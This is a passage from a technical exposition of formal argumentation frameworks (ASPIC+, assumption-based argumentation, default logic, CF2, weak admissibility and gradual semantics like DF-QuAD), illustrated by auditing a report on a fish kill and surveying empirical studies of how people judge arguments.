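Dung's framework does not specify which attacks belong in the graph, but ASPIC+ generates them from premises and rules. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018) places ASPIC+ between bare graphs and particular logics because it makes only minimal assumptions about the language and the rules.

The user of ASPIC+ supplies strict rules (→), defeasible rules (⇒) and a knowledge base. The knowledge base contains *axioms*, which are certain and cannot be attacked, and *ordinary premises*, which can be. Defeasible rules can be named so that other rules can refer to them. Each premise is an argument, and applying a rule to the conclusions of existing arguments produces a longer argument that contains those arguments as *subarguments*.

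For the river case, let the ordinary premises be r (the high reading), o (the overdue calibration), p (the passed check) and w (the witness's report), and let k again mean that the discharge killed the fish. Four defeasible rules are enough:

- d₁: r ⇒ k
- d₂: o ⇒ ¬d₁
- d₃: p ⇒ ¬d₂
- d₄: w ⇒ ¬k

Here ¬d₁ means that rule d₁ does not apply in this case. Prakken's definitions then determine which arguments attack which. An argument can undermine only ordinary premises and rebut only the conclusions of defeasible steps. It undercuts a step by concluding that the rule used there does not apply. An attack can target any subargument of the other argument. From the four rules, a program derives that B undercuts A, C undercuts B, and A and D rebut each other.

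Nobody has to draw the attack arrows by hand, but the way someone writes the rules still affects what kind of attack B makes. If they wrote o ⇒ ¬k instead of o ⇒ ¬d₁, B would become a rebuttal.

The type of attack can also depend on how much of an argument someone writes down. Modgil and Prakken, in *Abstract Rule-Based Argumentation*, imagine that we believe John was in Holland Park one morning and conclude that he was in London. Jan says he met John in Amsterdam at about the same time. If our belief about the park is a bare premise, Jan's testimony undermines it. If we add that we saw John there while jogging, the belief becomes the conclusion of a defeasible step, and the same testimony rebuts it. We then learn that John is suspected of a robbery in the park and that Jan is his friend. This information undercuts the step from Jan's testimony to the conclusion that John was in Amsterdam.

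### From attacks to defeats

In ASPIC+, a rebutting or undermining attack succeeds as a defeat unless the subargument it targets is strictly preferred to the attacker. An undercutting attack succeeds regardless of preferences. ASPIC+ then applies Dung's semantics to the arguments, using defeats in place of attacks.

If we prefer D to A, perhaps because the witness took a dated photograph of the fish, D still defeats A but A no longer defeats D. Nothing defeats C or D, so F(∅) = {C, D} and the iteration stops there. A is now out rather than undecided, and {C, D} is the only preferred extension. Preferring A to D would instead put A in and D out, but it would not protect A from B, because an unanswered undercutter defeats the inference from the instrument's reading however much we trust the instrument.

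Comparing only the parts in conflict matters when an argument has several steps. Suppose the report first infers from the reading that ammonia was high, and then that the ammonia killed the fish. If a second sensor's reading contradicts the first inference, it has to be compared with that inference alone. According to Prakken, comparing whole arguments instead can lead to inconsistent results.

The user still has to say which arguments are preferable. ASPIC+ accepts any ordering of arguments, and two standard orderings are based on rankings of the rules and premises. The *last-link* ordering compares the last defeasible rules in the two arguments, and compares their premises only if neither argument has a defeasible rule. The *weakest-link* ordering compares all their defeasible rules and all their ordinary premises. Under the usual method of comparing sets of rules or premises, a set is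 weaker if one of its elements ranks below every element of the other.

Prakken gives an example where the two orderings disagree. Someone was apparently born in Scotland and loves fitness. People born in Scotland are normally Scottish (d₁), Scots normally like whisky (d₂), and fitness lovers normally don't (d₃). Suppose d₁ is the weakest rule and d₂ the strongest, and we are less sure of the person's birthplace than of their love of fitness.

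- Last link compares d₂ with d₃. Since d₂ is stronger, we conclude that the person likes whisky.
- Weakest link compares {d₁, d₂} with {d₃}, and the two premises with each other. The whisky argument contains the weaker rule and the weaker premise, so we conclude that the person does not like whisky.

Prakken finds the second answer more reasonable, since doubt about whether the person is Scottish should weaken everything that depends on it. His legal example has the same form. Snoring in a library counts as misbehaviour, people who misbehave may be denied access, and professors may not be denied access. Some prefer last link here because the conflict is between the two rules about access, and the rule about snoring has no bearing on which should prevail.

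An audit of empirical claims would therefore normally use the weakest-link ordering. But a report that goes from an ammonia reading to a breach of the factory's permit combines factual and legal reasoning, and the auditor may have to use a different ordering for each.

Last link has a further drawback for AI output. It ranks any argument without defeasible rules, such as a bare premise, above any argument that has one. Suppose the auditor enters r as an ordinary premise and then argues that the sensor's log has no such entry, so presumably the sensor gave no such reading. Under Prakken's definitions this objection is weaker than r and fails, however reliable the log is. The auditor can avoid this by entering "the report states r" as the premise, deriving r from it by a defeasible rule, and ranking that rule below the one about logs.

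Once someone has fixed the rules and the ordering, different programs should return the same verdicts. Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) checked this for the scoring software in *ArgGYM*, a benchmark that tests language models on ASPIC+ problems, by running a separately written ASPIC+ program on all 11,400 theory evaluations in the released tasks. The second program reproduced every stored grounded status and every answer about the other semantics. The agreement covers only the third step of an audit, because both programs received theories that were already formal.

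### Assumption-based argumentation

*Assumption-based argumentation* (ABA) places all uncertainty in assumptions. Its rules have no exceptions, every assumption has a *contrary*, and one argument attacks another by concluding the contrary of an assumption the other uses. *Constrained Assumption-Based Argumentation Frameworks (Extended Version with Proofs)* (De Angelis, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with tax rules. People with an income must pay tax, assuming they are not exempt. People who earn no more than 16,000 are exempt, assuming a salary is their only income, and a foreign income of 10,000 or more counts as another income. For someone with an income of 15,000, the argument for exemption attacks the argument for paying. If the tax office later discovers a foreign income of 12,000, a third argument attacks the exemption and reinstates the duty to pay, just as C reinstates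 A. Standard ABA needs separate rules for each person and each amount. De Angelis and colleagues let rules contain variables and numerical conditions, so one rule can cover infinitely many cases. An auditor may like the format because it lists every doubtful point as an assumption, but whoever writes the rules has to think of each assumption in advance.

### When the accepted conclusions contradict each other

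A program can follow Dung's definitions correctly and still accept a contradiction, because "conflict-free" refers only to the attacks in the graph. This can happen with the method that Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) describe in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* for checking claims against retrieved documents. One model finds pairs of documents that contradict each other, and another scores each document's credibility. Each contradiction becomes an attack by the more credible document on the less credible one, and a tie produces no attack. The graph therefore has no cycles, so all the semantics agree. But if the sensor log and the witness statement had equal scores and no other document attacked them, the grounded extension would contain both. In ASPIC+, two equally strong rebuttals defeat each other, and the grounded extension contains neither.

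Caminada and Amgoud, in *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms*, proposed conditions, now known as *rationality postulates*, that the output of a rule-based system should meet. Prakken states four of them for ASPIC+, each of which applies to every extension:

- *Closure under subarguments*: an extension that contains an argument also contains all its subarguments.
- *Closure under strict rules*: anything that strict rules derive from the accepted conclusions is itself an accepted conclusion.
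- *Direct consistency*: no accepted conclusion is the negation of another.
- *Indirect consistency*: the accepted conclusions stay free of contradiction after we add everything that strict rules derive from them.

A bare graph has no conclusions or rules, so nobody can state the last three for it. This is one reason for an auditor to ask for the formalization as well as the graph.

A careless set of strict rules is enough to violate them. Take the two documents that date the fish deaths to Monday and to Wednesday, and suppose someone writes

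- document 1 ⇒ Monday
- document 2 ⇒ Wednesday
- Monday → dead by Tuesday
- Wednesday → not dead by Tuesday

One argument concludes that the fish were dead by Tuesday, and the other that they were not. Each conclusion follows by a strict step, so nothing can rebut it. No rule concludes "not Monday" or "not Wednesday", so nothing rebuts the earlier steps either. The graph therefore has no attacks, and every semantics accepts both conclusions.

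The remedy is to add the *transposition* of each strict rule, which reverses the rule and negates both sides. If fish that died on Monday were dead by Tuesday, then fish that were not dead by Tuesday did not die on Monday. With this rule, the second document supports an argument for "not Monday", which rebuts the first document's defeasible step. The other transposition lets the first document rebut the second document's defeasible step in the same way. If neither argument is preferred, the grounded extension now contains neither date, and each of the two preferred extensions contains a different date.

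Prakken shows that the apparently simpler solution of allowing attacks on strict conclusions fails. In his example, a person wears a ring, which suggests marriage, and parties a lot, which suggests being a bachelor. If such attacks are allowed and there are no preferences, one stable extension includes the conclusions "married" and "bachelor" but not "not a bachelor", even though this follows strictly from "married".

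Modgil and Prakken proved that ASPIC+ satisfies the consistency postulates if the strict rules include their transpositions, the axioms are consistent, and the preference ordering meets some technical conditions. The last-link and weakest-link orderings both meet those conditions. For a finite list of simple rules, a program can check whether the transpositions are included and the axioms are consistent.

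Adding all of classical logic as strict rules creates another problem, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. A program could combine A's conclusion with D's and derive that the river was not in flood that week, which would rebut an unrelated argument from a rain gauge. The grounded extension contains neither A nor D, so it has no defence against this rebuttal and may also lose the conclusion that the river was in flood. A single unresolved conflict could therefore undermine unrelated conclusions throughout a long report. Prakken describes a variant of ASPIC+, developed with Diana Grooters, that prevents the problem by applying strict rules only to consistent sets of statements and not allowing one strict step to follow another.

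### Default logic as an argumentation framework

Reiter's default logic does not define attacks between arguments, but Dung showed how to translate a default theory into an argumentation framework. Each argument is a pair (K, c), where K is a set of justifications and c is a conclusion that follows from the facts by deduction and by defaults whose justifications all belong to K. One argument attacks another if its conclusion negates a justification in the other's K.

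Dung proved that the extensions of the default theory correspond exactly to the stable extensions of this framework. In the river case, the Reading default relies on k ∧ ¬u, where u means that the sensor was unreliable. The Overdue default relies on u ∧ ¬p and attacks the Reading default's argument by concluding u. The fact p yields an argument that has no justifications, so nothing can attack it, and it attacks the argument for u. The arguments for k and ¬k attack each other. The framework has two stable extensions, one with k and one with ¬k, matching the two that default logic gave. Both formalisms describe the same reasoning, but the defaults show what each conclusion rests on, while the graph shows which conclusions threaten those assumptions.

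The translation also lets us apply other semantics to a default theory. Dung's example is a theory with the fact q and one paradoxical default, which concludes p if ¬p is consistent with what we believe. Applying the default violates its own condition, so the theory has no extension in Reiter's logic, not even one with only q and its consequences. The preferred extension of the corresponding framework still includes q but not the paradoxical argument.

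Dung divides any argumentation system into a unit that generates arguments and attacks and a unit that evaluates them. He writes the evaluation unit as two clauses of a logic program: an argument is acceptable if it is not defeated, and it is defeated if an acceptable argument attacks it. Whether we get the stable extensions or the grounded extension depends on which standard semantics for logic programs we use. The rest of the program consists of the attacks, which somebody has to supply or derive from rules.

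## Why do experts disagree about which conclusions to accept?

Two auditors can run correct programs on the same graph and get opposite verdicts, because the programs apply different semantics. Suppose a technician, Dan, says that the river sensor was broken, which undercuts the report's argument A. Ann, Bo and Cy each reply that Dan is a liar, but Ann also calls Bo a liar, Bo calls Cy one, and Cy calls Ann one. Here an argument counts as accepted if every extension contains it, rejected if every extension attacks it, and undecided otherwise. Grounded and preferred semantics leave A undecided. The CF2 semantics accepts A, and a semantics based on *weak admissibility* accepts Dan's argument and rejects A.

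The researchers who defend these semantics disagree about a few patterns that recur in graphs, and they argue mostly from small examples.

### Conclusions that conflicting arguments share

Suppose one laboratory traces the ammonia to the factory's north outfall and rules out the south one, while a second laboratory reports the reverse. They cannot both be right, but either finding implies that the ammonia came from the factory. Every extension supports that conclusion, but by different arguments, so logicians call it a *floating conclusion*.

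Default logic accepts all floating conclusions under skeptical reasoning, because its extensions are sets of statements, and each one contains the conclusion. Grounded semantics accepts none, because its single extension contains neither of the conflicting arguments. Under preferred semantics, acceptance depends on whether we require the same argument in every extension or only the same conclusion.

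Horty (2002) argues in *Skepticism and floating conclusions* that a skeptic may reject such conclusions. In his example, a man wants to put a large deposit on a yacht that he can afford only if he inherits half a million dollars. His dying parents each have that much. His brother, who has never been wrong, writes that their father is leaving his money to the brother and their mother is leaving hers to the man. His equally reliable sister writes that their mother is leaving her money to the sister and their father is leaving his to the man. Both letters imply that the man will get his half million. But at least one letter is wrong, and both might be, in which case the brother and sister could inherit everything.

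Horty suggests imagining that the brother's letter arrives first. If the sister's letter ought to make the man any less confident about the money, then a floating conclusion is less secure than the same conclusion supported by an unopposed argument. Horty also points out that the usual view assumes one of the extensions must be right. On that assumption the conclusion follows, because every extension contains it, but a skeptic need not believe that any of them is right.

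One reply is that each letter makes two separate claims. If we enter each claim as its own default, default logic gives four extensions, and in one of them the man inherits nothing, so the floating conclusion no longer follows. Horty calls this "wishful formalization", because the user adjusts the input until the logic gives the desired output.

Prakken, in *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning*, agrees that some floating conclusions are unwarranted but still thinks a logic should allow them. If one witness says that the suspect stabbed the victim and another says that he shot him, we should not yet conclude that he killed the victim. Prakken explains that the formalization omits our knowledge that witnesses who contradict each other lose credibility. When he adds this as a defeasible rule, it undercuts both testimonies, and the floating conclusion no longer follows. No such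 rule applies to Brygt Rykkje, who was born in the Netherlands and has a Norwegian name. Dutch and Norwegian people both normally like ice skating. The conflict over his nationality casts no doubt on either generalization, so we can conclude that he likes skating.

Schuster, Broersen and Prakken (2023), in *On Floating Conclusions*, compared ten examples. After informally asking people, most of them academics, they judged that we should accept the floating conclusion in four examples and reject it in six. They find the appeal to missing rules incomplete, because it doesn't explain why a rule seems to be missing in some examples and not in others. Their proposal is to accept floating conclusions by default and to allow reasons for rejecting them. They give two such reasons:

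- There is a plausible compromise from which the conclusion does not follow. If Anna says that a cup is red and Ben says that it is yellow, it may be orange. We can still conclude that its colour has a longer wavelength than blue, but not that it is a primary colour.
- The conflict discredits the sources themselves, as it does with the two letters about the wills.

No semantics can determine from the shape of the graph alone whether a compromise between two conflicting conclusions is possible. In two examples from Horty, Mary works in Vancouver and her spouse works in Toronto, while Carol works in College Park, Maryland, and her spouse works in Alexandria, Virginia. People tend to live where they work and where their spouse lives, so the same defaults apply to both women. Mary presumably lives in Vancouver or Toronto, but Carol may well live in Washington, between the two workplaces. Only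 someone who knows the distances can tell the cases apart. For the two laboratories, an auditor would have to ask whether both could be wrong, perhaps because the ammonia came from a farm upstream.

Sometimes an institution has already decided which conclusions to accept. Police find a man with stolen jewellery, and he says he bought it, so he either stole it or bought stolen goods, and both are crimes. According to Schuster and colleagues, a German court can convict him of the crime with the lighter penalty, but a Dutch court needs evidence of which crime he committed.

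### When a rescued argument should stay defeated

Most nonmonotonic logics allow reinstatement, but Horty has objected to one form of it. Prakken discusses his example of three defaults, of which the more specific ones take priority:

- Microsoft employees tend to be millionaires.
- New Microsoft employees tend to have less than half a million dollars.
- New Microsoft employees in department X tend to have at least half a million.

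For a new employee in department X, the third default defeats the second, which was the only objection to the first. Reinstatement then leads to the conclusion that the employee is a millionaire, although the most specific information supports only half a million. Horty concludes that reinstatement is invalid when all three arguments conflict over their final conclusions. He accepts it when the third argument attacks an earlier step of the second, so he accepts that C reinstates A in the river case.

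Prakken agrees that we should not call the employee a millionaire, but he blames the formalization. New employees are exceptions to the default about employees in general, whichever department they work in. He therefore adds a rule that being new undercuts the first default. The default about department X does not attack this undercutter, so the first default stays blocked.

His defence of reinstatement uses a case with the same structure but a different answer. John says that the suspect stabbed the victim. Bob, who is more credible, says that the suspect did not kill the victim, and Al, who is more credible still, says that the suspect did. Once Al has overruled Bob, nothing opposes John's testimony, and it seems reasonable to accept it. The cases differ because Bob's word only outweighs John's, whereas statistics about a small group replace those about a larger group that contains it.

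If Prakken is right, this dispute belongs to the first step of an audit rather than the third. A program can apply reinstatement, but the person who writes the rules must decide whether each exception cancels the general rule or outweighs it. Prakken warns against adjusting the rules in each example to get the desired result and asks for general principles that depend on the domain. Without such principles, Horty's complaint about wishful formalization would apply here too.

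### Sources that discredit each other in a circle

Preferred semantics accepts none of Ann, Bo and Cy, so nobody answers Dan, and A remains undecided.

If Ann and Bo were the only accusers, and each accused the other and Dan, there would be two preferred extensions, one with Ann and one with Bo, and both would contain A. With four accusers in a circle, two who do not accuse each other can be accepted together, so preferred semantics accepts A again. The verdict on the sensor therefore depends on whether the number of accusers in the circle is odd or even. This is hard to justify, since all the accusers say that Dan is lying in every version.

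CF2 removes this dependence. It divides the graph into *strongly connected components*, which are groups of arguments that can all reach one another by following the attacks, and then works through the components in the direction of the attacks:

1. Ann, Bo and Cy form the first component. CF2 chooses a largest possible conflict-free set from it, meaning one to which no other member of the component can be added without conflict. There are three such sets, each with one witness.
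2. Whichever witness CF2 chooses attacks Dan, so it deletes Dan's argument.
3. A has no remaining attacker, so CF2 accepts it.

The three extensions contain different witnesses, but all contain A. Critics object that CF2 gives up the requirement of defence. For example, the extension with Ann and A contains nothing that counters Cy's accusation against Ann.

CF2 also gives an odd result when six witnesses stand in a circle and each accuses the next. One of its extensions contains only the first and fourth witnesses. The second is excluded because the first accuses him. The third then has no accepted accuser, but he is excluded too, because he accuses the fourth. This result is unnecessary in an even circle, since the first, third and fifth witnesses can be accepted together, and so can the second, fourth and sixth.

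*SCF2* (Cramer and van der Torre, 2019) fixes this with a new semantics. SCF2 first deletes every argument that attacks itself, then proceeds like CF2 with one more condition on the sets it may choose. A set must contain an argument if it contains none of the argument's attackers and neither the argument nor any of its attackers lies on an odd cycle. This condition excludes the set with only the first and fourth witnesses.

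They also require that deleting an argument that every extension attacks change nothing, since nobody in a debate would put such an argument forward. Preferred semantics fails this test. Suppose A and D attack each other, X attacks D, and A attacks X. The only preferred extension is {A}, because D cannot be defended against X. If we delete X, which {A} attacks, {D} also becomes a preferred extension and A is no longer accepted. Under preferred semantics, an auditor could therefore break a deadlock between two arguments by adding an objection that is itself rejected.

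### Objections that no one could accept

Suppose an unsigned note in the factory's files says that unsigned documents there are worthless. The sensor log is also unsigned, so the note attacks both the log and itself. Under Dung's definitions, the log can be accepted only if an accepted argument attacks the note, and none does. Dung listed this as an open problem because a self-defeating attacker arguably should not count.

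Baumann, Brewka and Ulbricht (2020), in *Revisiting the Foundations of Abstract Argumentation*, propose that a set need answer only those attackers that have some chance of acceptance. For a set E, they define the *reduct* as the graph that remains after we delete E and everything that E attacks. E is *weakly admissible* if

1. E is conflict-free, and
2. no attacker of E belongs to a weakly admissible set of the reduct.

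The definition refers to itself, but the process ends in a finite graph because each reduct of a nonempty set is a smaller graph. To test the set containing only the log, we delete the log, which leaves the note. The note attacks itself, so no conflict-free set contains it, and the log is acceptable.

The same reasoning rules out Ann, Bo and Cy. To test Ann alone, we delete her and everyone she attacks, including Bo. Cy then has no attacker left and counts as a serious objection to Ann, so she fails the test. By symmetry, Bo and Cy fail too. None of the people who contradict Dan can be defended, so weak admissibility accepts him, and his argument defeats A. CF2 rejects Dan because each way of choosing a witness from the circle leaves somebody who contradicts him. If an outsider discredited Bo, Cy would become credible again, and weak admissibility would reject Dan too.

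A weakly admissible set can leave out the argument that defends its members. Bodanza (2025), in *Cogent argument extensions are weakly admissible but not vice versa*, gives a chain of three arguments with the same structure as C, B and A in the river case. There, {A} is weakly admissible even without C, because C keeps B from being acceptable. An auditor should ask for a maximal set, here {A, C}, or the printout will omit the calibration check that defends the report. In a version of assumption-based argumentation where assumptions can support one another, weak admissibility no longer completely ignores self-attackers. *On Strong and Weak Admissibility in Non-Flat Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) shows that self-attackers do not affect the assumptions they attack, but do compromise the assumptions that support them.

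Andrews, San Mauro and Spoerl (2026), in *Tenability and Weak Semantics*, relax a different requirement. In their example, Miss Scarlett denies that she was at the scene of a crime. Colonel Mustard says he saw her leave by the west exit, and Mr Green says he saw her leave by the east exit, so they contradict each other as well as her. Mrs White says that Mustard was with her and Professor Plum in the lounge all evening. Plum says that Green and Mrs White were with him in the study. Miss Scarlett can use White's testimony against Mustard or Plum's against Green, but she cannot rely on both because White and Plum contradict each other.

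There are two preferred extensions, White with Green and Plum with Mustard. Each contains one of Miss Scarlett's accusers, Green or Mustard, so preferred semantics rejects her denial. Andrews and colleagues consider this unfair because she must answer both accusers in one consistent story, although no consistent opponent could make both accusations. They call an argument *tenable* if its proponent can always win this game. Players take turns adding arguments to an earlier position while keeping it free of conflict. Each new position must counterattack every argument in the other player's last position that attacks it, and the opponent must also make an attack that the proponent has not yet answered. A player who cannot move loses, and the proponent also wins if the game never ends. Miss Scarlett can answer Mustard with White, or Green with Plum, so her denial is tenable.

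Every admissible set is tenable, so in the river case the reading and the witness are both tenable, even though they contradict each other. Andrews and colleagues say they are modelling plausibility rather than proof. Tenability is therefore a better test for a claim that stands until refuted, such as a defendant's denial, than for a claim an AI report has to establish.

### Whether an unresolved conflict spreads

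Suppose residents have complained about the factory's outfall, and outfalls that draw complaints should normally be closed. Under a stronger rule, an outfall that did not kill the fish should normally stay open. The sensor reading and the witness's account still conflict on what killed the fish, and neither outweighs the other. Should the authorities close the outfall?

Under defeasible logic, with the proof conditions given earlier, they should. The logic cannot prove that the discharge was harmless, so the rule for keeping the outfall open lacks a premise and does not apply. Logicians call this *ambiguity blocking*, because the conflict does not carry over to later conclusions. ASPIC+ with grounded semantics leaves the question undecided, because the witness's argument is one of the "zombies" described earlier, and this is called *ambiguity propagation*.

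Horty has defended discarding defeated arguments immediately, so that they can't affect other arguments. Prakken reports Horty's example of Larry, a public defender who rents a home in Brentwood. Lawyers are normally rich but public defenders are not, and Brentwood residents are normally rich but people who rent there are not. Each argument that Larry is rich is defeated by a more specific argument that he isn't. But in Dung's semantics, the argument that he is rich because he is a lawyer still counts against the argument from renting, and the argument that he is rich because he lives in Brentwood still counts against the argument from being a public defender. It therefore doesn't follow skeptically that Larry is not rich, whereas it does follow if we discard the two defeated arguments first.

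Prakken again prefers to add the missing exceptions, after which Dung's semantics gives the right answer for Larry. He objects to early discarding with the example of Dixon, a Quaker and Republican who lives in Chicago. Being a Quaker suggests that Dixon is a pacifist, while being a Republican suggests that he is not. Pacifists normally have no gun, and this default outweighs a weaker one that people in Chicago have a gun. If both arguments about pacifism are discarded because they conflict, only the Chicago default remains, and we must conclude that Dixon has a gun. Early discarding, which Horty regards as especially skeptical, then accepts a conclusion that a less skeptical policy would leave open.

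But Prakken accepts blocking when the conflict is about credibility. If two spies disagree about where the enemy has gone, and each report undercuts the other, neither report is a reason to doubt a separate default that the mountains are safe. Whether it is prudent to keep that default depends on what happens if one of the spies is right. In the river case, an auditor who recommends closing the outfall should mention that the stronger reason against closing it is still in dispute.

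### What people accept

Because these arguments rely heavily on intuitions about examples, some researchers have tested what people accept. *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* (Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues, 2010) found that confidence in an argument fell when a second argument attacked it and recovered when a third attacked the second. The test depended on readers seeing these attacks as one-way, but *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2018) found that among new readers of the same materials, only 17% of students and 44% of experts saw them that way.

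Cramer and Guillaume wrote new arguments and gave them to 130 students in Luxembourg. Each student judged the arguments alone, discussed them in a group, and then gave a final judgement. In one graph, two arguments attacked each other and both attacked B, which attacked A. Preferred semantics and CF2 accept A and reject B, whereas grounded semantics leaves both undecided. When the arguments were about scientific publications, preferred semantics and CF2 predicted every answer about A and B, and grounded semantics predicted none. When they were about news reports, preferred semantics and CF2 predicted 67.5% of the answers and grounded semantics predicted 27.5%. The results may have differed because one of the news arguments said that Donald Trump had shot a lion.

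Another graph had the structure of the Ann, Bo and Cy example. CF2's prediction matched 56% of the answers about A and B, the shared prediction of grounded and preferred semantics matched 12%, and the remaining 32% matched neither. Only 25 students saw this graph, all with the same set of arguments, so the result is weak evidence for CF2.

The second study, *Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2019), used 12 graphs with 60 arguments in total. Its 61 students had to find treasure on an island whose inhabitants called one another untrustworthy. The island was imaginary so that the students could not rely on what they already knew. They saw a drawing of each graph and again discussed it in groups. The table shows how many of their final judgements each semantics predicted.

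| Semantics | All 61 students | 49 mostly coherent students | 27 of these who departed from grounded semantics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 75.0% | 82.8% | 73.1% |
| CF2 | 75.5% | 82.2% | 79.8% |
| Preferred | 68.4% | 75.2% | 73.7% |

Grounded semantics did as well as CF2, and both did better than preferred semantics. However, grounded semantics leaves 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, so students who answered "undecided" whenever they had any doubt would match it closely. Cramer and Guillaume suggest that more students used this strategy than in the first study because the task was harder, but they have not tested that explanation. CF2's lead in the last column is also weaker evidence than it looks, because that column includes only students who gave at least one coherent answer that grounded semantics did not predict.

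CF2 matched the students' judgments well except on the graph with a circle of six, which only 33% of the 27 students judged as CF2 does. On that graph, 60% agreed with SCF2 and preferred semantics. SCF2 therefore fits the data slightly better than CF2 overall, but Cramer and van der Torre report that the difference is not significant and call for further studies.

These experiments are more useful for showing where readers are likely to misunderstand a verdict than for deciding which semantics an audit should use. Prakken doubts that anyone's intuitions are fit for that decision, because logicians have seen too much formalism, untrained people often misunderstand the patterns, and training them passes on the logicians' bias. Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning on conflicting information*, themselves describe the semantics as "multiple competing norms" rather than one standard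 of correct reasoning. An audit is also supposed to catch mistakes that readers would make, so agreement with readers cannot be its standard. Choosing a semantics by such agreement is risky. CF2, for example, violates closure under strict rules in ASPIC+, as Cramer and Guillaume note, so it may accept some claims without accepting what strictly follows from them.

### What an auditor can report

An auditor who must give a single verdict can use grounded semantics. Every CF2 or preferred extension contains the whole grounded extension, so supporters of those semantics have no reason to dispute what it accepts. But grounded semantics often leaves the question undecided, and an auditor using it cannot even conclude that Rykkje likes skating. An undecided argument can still be a reason for caution, so nobody should drink from a river when the argument that it is poisoned is undecided.

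The alternative is to compute several semantics and report which ones the verdict depends on. The results for this section's examples would be as follows, where "weakly preferred" means the largest weakly admissible sets.

| Argument in question | Grounded | Preferred | CF2 | Weakly preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, when Ann and Bo accuse each other and Dan | undecided | accepted | accepted | accepted |
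| A, when Ann, Bo and Cy accuse one another in a circle and all accuse Dan | undecided | undecided | accepted | rejected |
| The sensor log attacked by the unsigned note | undecided | undecided | accepted | accepted |
| Miss Scarlett's denial | undecided | rejected | rejected | rejected |

Such a table is most useful if the auditor adds the reason for each disagreement. In the second row, the conclusion depends on whether three people who discredit one another can jointly discredit a fourth. Someone can inspect the sensor to find out whether it was broken, without settling that question in general. Prakken makes a similar point about the witnesses who disagree over whether the suspect stabbed or shot the victim. Before drawing a conclusion, a judge would ask them whether they had heard any sound.

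## Can these formalisms express how strong the evidence is?

The semantics described so far accept an argument, reject it or leave it undecided. Preferences add a ranking, but a slight preference for an instrument's reading over a witness's report has the same effect as an overwhelming one. Empirical evidence varies in strength, and a *gradual semantics* represents this by giving each argument a numerical strength, usually between 0 and 1.

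### Attack, support and base strength

The usual input is a *quantitative bipolar argumentation framework* (QBAF). *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a set of arguments, an attack relation, a support relation, and a function that gives each argument a *base strength* between 0 and 1. The base strength rates the argument on its own. The semantics then computes a final strength that also reflects the argument's attackers and supporters.

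One widely used rule is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016), in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*, designed it for comparing decision options, because an earlier method could produce sudden jumps in strength. DF-QuAD first combines the final strengths v₁, …, vₙ of an argument's attackers into one number:

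F(v₁, …, vₙ) = 1 − (1 − v₁) × … × (1 − vₙ)

It does the same for the supporters, and F is 0 if there are none. Let a be the combined attack, s the combined support and v₀ the base strength. The final strength is then

- v₀ + (1 − v₀)(s − a), if s is at least a;
- v₀ − v₀(a − s), if a is greater than s.

For the fish report, we make the claim that the discharge killed the fish a separate node with a neutral base strength of 0.5. The sensor reading (A, base strength 0.8) supports the claim and the witness (D, 0.6) attacks it. The overdue calibration (B, 0.7) attacks A, and the morning check (C, 0.9) attacks B. We start with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports:

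1. C and D keep their base strengths of 0.9 and 0.6.
2. B falls to 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.07.
3. A falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.07 = 0.744.
4. The claim rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.744 − 0.6) = 0.572.

| Arguments entered | Strength of A | Strength of the claim | Grounded label of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | in |
| A, B | 0.24 | 0.62 | out |
| A, B, C | 0.744 | 0.872 | in |
| A, B, D | 0.24 | 0.32 | out |
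| A, B, C, D | 0.744 | 0.572 | undecided |

The last row is more informative to an auditor than "undecided" because it shows the claim slightly ahead. In the second row, the claim has a strength of 0.62. Freedman and colleagues' system labels a claim true if its strength exceeds 0.5, so it would accept this one even though nobody has answered the objection to its only support. Accepting it is reasonable if overdue sensors are usually still accurate. If B shows that the reading is worthless, B needs a base strength of 1, which reduces A's strength to 0 and returns the claim's strength to 0.5.

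The first and third rows show that an objection lowers the claim's strength even after C has answered it. Whether it should depends on what "strength" means. In *Philosophical reflections on Argument Strength and Gradual Acceptability*, Prakken separates logical strength (how well the premises and the other arguments support the conclusion), dialectical strength (how well the argument is defended in a discussion) and rhetorical strength (how persuasive it is). Many gradual semantics rank an argument with no attackers above one whose attackers have all been answered. This makes sense if strength means having few points open to challenge. But Prakken also suggests counting the critical questions an argument has survived, and by that measure an argument based on a sensor that passed a check is stronger than one based on a sensor that nobody questioned.

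The result also depends on the formula. The *quadratic energy* semantics, which Han and colleagues set out alongside DF-QuAD, subtracts the sum of the attackers' strengths from the sum of the supporters' strengths. The base strength then moves toward 1 if the difference z is positive, or toward 0 if it is negative, by z²/(1 + z²) of the distance, so small differences have almost no effect. With the same graph and base strengths, the claim's final strength is 0.505.

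### Counting one source twice

Suppose the report also cites a newspaper article that says ammonia was high, and the newspaper got its figure from the same sensor. If someone enters the article as a second supporter, with the same base strength and the same attacker B, both supporters end with a strength of 0.744. Their combined support is 1 − 0.256² = 0.934, and the claim's strength rises from 0.572 to 0.667, although nobody has taken another measurement. Under the quadratic energy model, it rises from 0.505 to 0.693.

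Repeating the same evidence can even reverse the verdict on a claim. With A, B and D in the graph, the claim scores 0.32. Four copies of the reading raise the score to 0.533, even though all four are open to the same unanswered objection about calibration. Under grounded semantics, the copies make no difference because B defeats all of them.

The cause is the function F, which is also the formula for the probability that at least one of several independent events occurs. F suits supporters that come from two separate instruments, but it has no input to indicate that two supporters share a source.

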